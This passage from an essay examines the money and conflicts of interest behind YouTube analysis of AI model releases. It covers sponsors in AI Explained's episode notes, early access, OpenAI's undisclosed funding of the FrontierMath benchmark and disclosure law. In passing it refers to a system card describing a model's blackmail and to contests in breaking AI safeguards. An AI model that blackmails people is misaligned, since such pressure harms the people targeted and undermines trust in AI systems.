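These figures are very uncertain. Where creators hadn't sent their own data, Abramovitch and Chen assumed that the average viewer watches a third of a video. One creator they ranked replied that the average viewer watches 12% of his podcasts, that they had undercounted his short videos by a factor of ten, and that his score should be 389 rather than 18. Abramovitch and Chen accepted that the data had errors but defended their estimate of his costs, because they count unpaid time. The weights are harder to settle, because two sensible people can disagree about them by a factor of ten.

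The same method gives a rough total of 340,000 hours spent watching AI Explained in a year, based on 3.11 million views, videos of about 20 minutes and a third of each watched. Nobody outside the channel knows what the videos cost to make, so hours per dollar can't be calculated.

A deeper problem with using such numbers to judge release analysis is that a minute spent on a misleading video counts as much as a minute spent on an accurate one, unless the person setting the weights notices the difference. No published study appears to have measured what viewers of release analysis learn, so both praise and criticism of these channels rest on the content of the videos and on guesses about their effect.

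Such a study wouldn't be hard to run. Soon after a launch, researchers could recruit about 2,000 adults who don't follow AI closely and randomly give each of them an analyst's video, a news article, the developer's announcement, the video's title and thumbnail alone, or a video on an unrelated subject. With 400 people in each group, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of people who answer a question correctly.

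Everyone would then take the same short quiz, with an answer key that two experts had checked against the system card. Some questions should test for exaggerated beliefs, such as whether the blackmail happened to a real person, and others for complacency, such as whether the model can carry out a complete attack on a test network. People would also rate their confidence in each answer, because a video does harm if it makes viewers more confident but no more accurate. A second quiz a month later would show what they remembered.

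Measuring how titles affect what viewers believe would need a separate experiment. Researchers would show half the viewers a video under a plain title and the other half the same video under a dramatic one, then compare what the two groups believed afterwards. YouTube already lets creators compare thumbnails in a similar way, but it picks the winner by watch time.

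## Sponsors, early access and conflicts of interest

Most release analysis is free to its audience. Funding comes from platform adverts, sponsors, paying members, products the analyst sells, and donors or employers who want the subject covered. Each source gives someone a stake in what the analyst says, and viewers can judge that stake only if they know about it.

### Who pays

Sponsorship is the most familiar arrangement. AI For Humans' *Is This The "AI Bubble" Finally Popping?* (2026) opens with an advert from HubSpot, a marketing software company, labelled "In partnership with". The advert offers help with making money from AI, and the issue below it argues that over-investment in AI is "a good thing". The hosts may well have thought so anyway, but the label at least lets readers consider whether the sponsor influenced them.

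Other analysts are funded by people who share their worries. Liron Shapira collects tax-deductible donations for Doom Debates, his show about the danger of AI catastrophe, through the non-profit Manifund. In *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH + Donation Drive* (Shapira, 2026), a stream of over two and a quarter hours, the two fundraising segments took about 16 minutes. Some presenters earn a salary instead. The writer Leighton Woodhouse announced in *Guess Who Doesn’t Think Human Extinction is Sci Fi?* that his job at The Midas Project, a group that monitors the AI industry, was to make YouTube videos.

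Membership may be the largest of Philip's several sources of income. In November 2025 he offered readers of his newsletter, Signal to Noise, a $7 monthly tier, while his episode notes advertise $9. A thousand members at those prices would bring in $84,000 to $108,000 a year before fees. He gets about 3.1 million YouTube views a year, so adverts would have to earn him at least $27 per thousand views to match that, which is more than most channels get. The amounts his sponsors pay aren't public.

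### The links in AI Explained's notes

The table covers 55 episodes from 28 October 2024 to 24 April 2026. It uses the episode notes collected by mypodcastdata and the notes for AI Explained's *GPT 5.5 Arrives, DeepSeek V4 Drops, and the Compute War Intensifies* (2026) and the episodes just before it. It counts the main outside link promoted in each episode's notes, excluding Philip's own products.

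| Organisation | What it does | Episodes | Evidence of payment in the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Career advice, with a focus on global risks | 13 | Link only |
| Gray Swan | Contests in breaking AI models' safeguards | 9 | Link only |
| MATS | Training for AI safety researchers | 3 | Link only |
| Epoch AI | Research and benchmarks | 2 | Named as sponsor once |
| Weights & Biases | Software for tracking AI experiments | 7 | Three links tagged "sponsorship" |
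| AssemblyAI | Speech-to-text software | 6 | Two links tagged "influencer" |
| Emergent Mind | Guide to AI research papers | 3 | Link only |
| Storyblocks | Stock video and images | 2 | Named as sponsor both times |
| GiveWell, British Red Cross | Charity | 2 | None; the links invite donations |
| No outside link | | 8 | |

Safety and evaluation bodies sponsored 27 of the 55 episodes, and companies selling AI products sponsored 16. Storyblocks, the only commercial sponsor with no stake in AI news, sponsored two.

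Only three sets of notes explicitly state that the video had a sponsor. Five more links contain tags that let the company see where a visitor came from. These tags are good evidence of a paid deal, but few viewers would read them. Many of the remaining links lead to a page with the channel's name in its address, which suggests an arrangement, but an organisation can set up such a page for a partner it doesn't pay.

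Philip may well disclose more in the videos themselves, and YouTube can add its own label. The notes for December 2024, for example, include a 34-second chapter called "Weight & Biases". The notes can also make it hard to tell adverts from news. In November 2024 they promoted AssemblyAI through an "influencer" link and listed its new model, Universal-2, among the episode's topics, alongside comments on OpenAI's Sora.

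AI Explained's fullest sponsorship notice, for Epoch AI in December 2025, names the sponsor and adds that the views in the video don't necessarily reflect Epoch AI's. That protects the sponsor from being blamed for Philip's opinions, but it doesn't tell viewers whether the sponsor had any say over them. MLST, a podcast about machine learning, is clearer on this point, stating in its notes for an episode made with Apollo Research that it "retained full editorial control". MLST also interviewed the team at Tufa Labs, which sponsors the show, about its own work on ARC-AGI-3. This is a bigger conflict than any in AI Explained's notes because the sponsor is the subject, but MLST discloses the sponsorship in the episode's notes.

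### Early access

Anthropic gave Philip early access to Claude 4 in May 2025. Google DeepMind seems to have briefed him on Genie 3 that August, since his episode came out two hours after the announcement and included "the pushback I gave the authors". The episode was the channel's most-watched video of the year, and being early must have helped, though playable worlds are also a popular subject.

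A developer can leave a critic off its next early-access list, and the critic will never be able to prove why. An analyst who knows this may soften a verdict without noticing, so the developer can benefit without threatening anyone.

Philip's later work shows little sign that early access softened his criticism. He began the Claude 4 episode with a chapter on three controversies and spent nearly two and a half minutes of the 12-minute Genie 3 episode on caveats. In April 2026 he criticised Anthropic over its claims about Mythos and reported that some users were furious with the company. Viewers can't tell, though, what he might have said without early access.

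The simplest safeguard is to buy the product, as Philip did in December 2024 when he paid for OpenAI's $200-a-month plan to test o1 pro mode. When early access is the only way to test a model in time, analysts can state the terms in one sentence, such as "The developer gave me three days' access and did not see this video." They should also repeat a few tests on the public version, because it can differ from the early-access version.

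### Who owns the test: FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark on whose hardest tier it reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. When Philip spent five minutes on it that month, he had no way of knowing who had funded it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the agreement barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI publicly without its permission. Epoch AI asked before the November launch and got permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3, which had its FrontierMath score as one of its main selling points. Epoch AI revealed the funding on 20 December, as Slashdot's *AI Benchmarking Organization Criticized For Waiting To Disclose Funding from OpenAI* recounts, but didn't yet explain who owned the questions or who could see them.

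In January 2025 a contractor using the name Meemi complained on the forum LessWrong, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that Epoch AI had not told contributors about OpenAI's funding of the benchmark. Meemi believed that even some of the benchmark paper's named authors hadn't known. Most people had assumed that the questions were private and that only Epoch AI would run the test. Meyer (2025), *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, in *Fortune*, took its headline from critics' description of the affair.

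Epoch AI then said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see the questions and solutions for all but 50. For those 50, which were still being prepared, OpenAI would get only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It apologised, and conceded that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, even if it couldn't name the company.

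This access did not necessarily inflate OpenAI's scores. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the o3 result was accurate, but The Decoder quoted him as saying that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-back problems.

Later evidence from the hardest tier suggests that OpenAI's access to the problems didn't help its models much. OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, with their solutions, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. In at least one of two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the held-back problems (25%) and three of those OpenAI had (11%). If access had helped much, GPT-5 Pro should have solved a larger share of the problems OpenAI had, though eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small benefit.

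A company can also gain from a test without training on it. Only OpenAI can try unreleased models on its share of the problems, and it can use the results to choose between versions. This arrangement has continued since the apology. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of them. Epoch AI admits that this exclusive access has "diminished confidence" in OpenAI's results. It has promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks and to give every company the same access.

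An analyst who quotes Astra's 97.6% should add that OpenAI paid for the test. A separate score for the problems OpenAI hasn't seen would be even better.

### SimpleBench and LM Council

No developer owns SimpleBench. Philip's team wrote the questions and runs the tests, so the conflicts are his own.

On an early version of the site, Philip invited companies to sponsor the benchmark or pay him to test private models. There is no sign that any model developer did either. SimpleBench did carry a "Powered by Weave" credit for a Weights & Biases product, but Weights & Biases had no model on the leaderboard.

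Private testing would be the riskier service because a developer could submit five versions of a model and release the one with the best score. If all five were equally good, random variation between runs would still give the top scorer an advantage of up to about 1.4 points. Only a tenth of a point separated the top two models in September 2026. The remedy is to promise in advance to publish every score, including those of unreleased versions, and to name whoever paid.

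By November 2026 the SimpleBench site no longer credited Weave and was inviting visitors to use the models on LM Council, Philip's own app. The app is free to try but has paid tiers, and he gives viewers a discount code for them. He also updates SimpleBench scores on the app before he updates them on the benchmark's own site.

Philip now has a small commercial reason to present the race as close, because his app for comparing models would be less useful if one model were best at everything. The race has in fact been close, and a presenter who wanted more viewers would be tempted instead to announce a clear new winner each month. The larger problem is that he writes the test questions, keeps most of them private, publishes the scores and also sells a related product. An outside group could rerun a few models on the private questions each year and report whether it got the same scores.

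His app, LM Council, takes most of its other scores from Epoch AI and Scale AI, which is a safeguard against his own bias. But Epoch AI has also sponsored his videos, and he questioned one of Meta's scores because Meta owns a stake in Scale AI. It is fair to apply the same standard to his app.

### Safety organisations that pay for coverage

A group that wants people to worry about AI has an interest in videos that worry them. A funder who followed Abramovitch and Chen's formula for valuing videos would count even an excellent video as harmful if it disagreed with the funder's message.

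If safety sponsors influenced individual episodes of AI Explained, those episodes might spend more time on safety. The notes also show the main link for nine of the ten release episodes whose chapters were timed earlier. Chapters plainly about safety took up 17% of the average episode linked to a safety or evaluation body and 20% of the others, or 37% and 30% on the wider count. Differences this small, in nine episodes, are no evidence of an effect. The share of time spent on safety differed far more between Anthropic's models and others.

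The sponsors could still shape the whole channel, and their funding is less varied than the table suggests. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $48 million in grants since 2022 from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving has also been a major funder of 80,000 Hours and MATS. Those two organisations and Epoch AI sponsored 18 of the 55 episodes. A presenter who lost one of these sponsors because of something he said might worry about losing the others.

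Epoch AI has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares. It discloses this and publishes its criteria for accepting partners, which include keeping full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It gives the size of most donations but not of its contracts with AI companies, so outsiders can't tell how much it depends on them.

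### Companies and political groups that pay creators

AI companies also pay creators directly, sometimes far more than a newsletter advert would bring in. CNBC reported in February 2026 that Google and Microsoft were paying some creators hundreds of thousands of dollars to promote their AI products. Such deals are mostly with lifestyle, business and technology influencers, and nothing published links AI Explained to one.

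The best-documented political case comes from outside AI. In August 2025 *Wired* reported that Chorus, a programme for Democratic-leaning influencers, was offering up to $8,000 a month with money from the Sixteen Thirty Fund, which doesn't have to name its donors. According to *Wired*, the contracts restricted what creators could disclose about the arrangement. Chorus disputed parts of the story. Groups on either side of the AI regulation debate could use the same model, and viewers would have no way to tell.

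### What the law requires

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides require people who endorse a product to disclose any "material connection" to the seller that the audience wouldn't expect. Money and free products count, and since 2023 the guides have listed early access as an example. The disclosure must be hard to miss. When an endorsement is both spoken and shown, the disclosure should be too. The Commission's staff advise against disclosing a connection only in a video's description, which many viewers never open.

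The United Kingdom has two overlapping sets of disclosure rules. The Advertising Standards Authority applies the advertising industry's code, which requires a clear label such as "Ad" when a company has paid a creator, in money or in kind, and had some control over the content. Consumer law can require disclosure of payment even when the company had no control. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to enforce that law itself, with fines of up to 10% of a business's worldwide turnover. A British presenter with American viewers may have to satisfy both countries' rules.

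These rules are mainly about selling products, so they protect viewers of release analysis much less than they appear to. They don't require a benchmark's owner to disclose who can see the questions, and they barely cover a grant for a documentary on AI risk. American federal election rules don't require influencers to disclose payments from a campaign. For most of the conflicts in this section, viewers depend on the presenter's own standards.

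### Does the money distort the coverage?

Even honest presenters who depend on sponsors and early access will tend to choose subjects that suit both, and viewers can't tell which videos they decided not to make. The best evidence that money can affect honest professionals this way comes from medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review led by Andreas Lundh found that manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies.

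There are several good replies to the concern that sponsorship biases AI Explained's release videos. Few of the channel's sponsors sell anything those videos review, unlike a drug company that sponsors trials of its own drug. No sponsor appears in more than a quarter of the episodes, and the membership gives Philip an income that doesn't depend on any of them. He also promotes himself as a presenter who avoids hype, so being caught favouring a sponsor would cost him more than one deal is worth.

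Disclosing a conflict of interest is a weak defence against biased advice. In experiments published in 2005, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had advisers help other people guess the value of jars of coins. The advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. Those who had to disclose this gave more inflated advice than those who didn't, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough. Reputation is also a limited safeguard, because presenters can lose it over mistakes that an audience can find, such as a wrong score, but not over a subject they quietly dropped.

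On the available evidence, sponsors probably have little effect on Philip's verdicts about particular models. Early access and the choice of subjects are more plausible sources of bias. Undisclosed ownership of a test is worse than either, because even a careful analyst will pass on the result in good faith.

Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Researchers could take one launch, list the claims made by analysts with and without early access, and check both sets against independent results six months later. If access distorts judgement, analysts who had it should make mistakes that favour the developer more often than those who didn't.

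Testing the effect of safety sponsors would take longer because the share of time AI Explained gives to safety varies so much between episodes. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points would take about 64 episodes with such a sponsor and 64 without. That is almost four years of videos at the channel's recent rate of 33 a year, so researchers would need to pool several channels. They would also need to know who paid for each video. The channels could help now by keeping a public list of sponsors, dates and terms.
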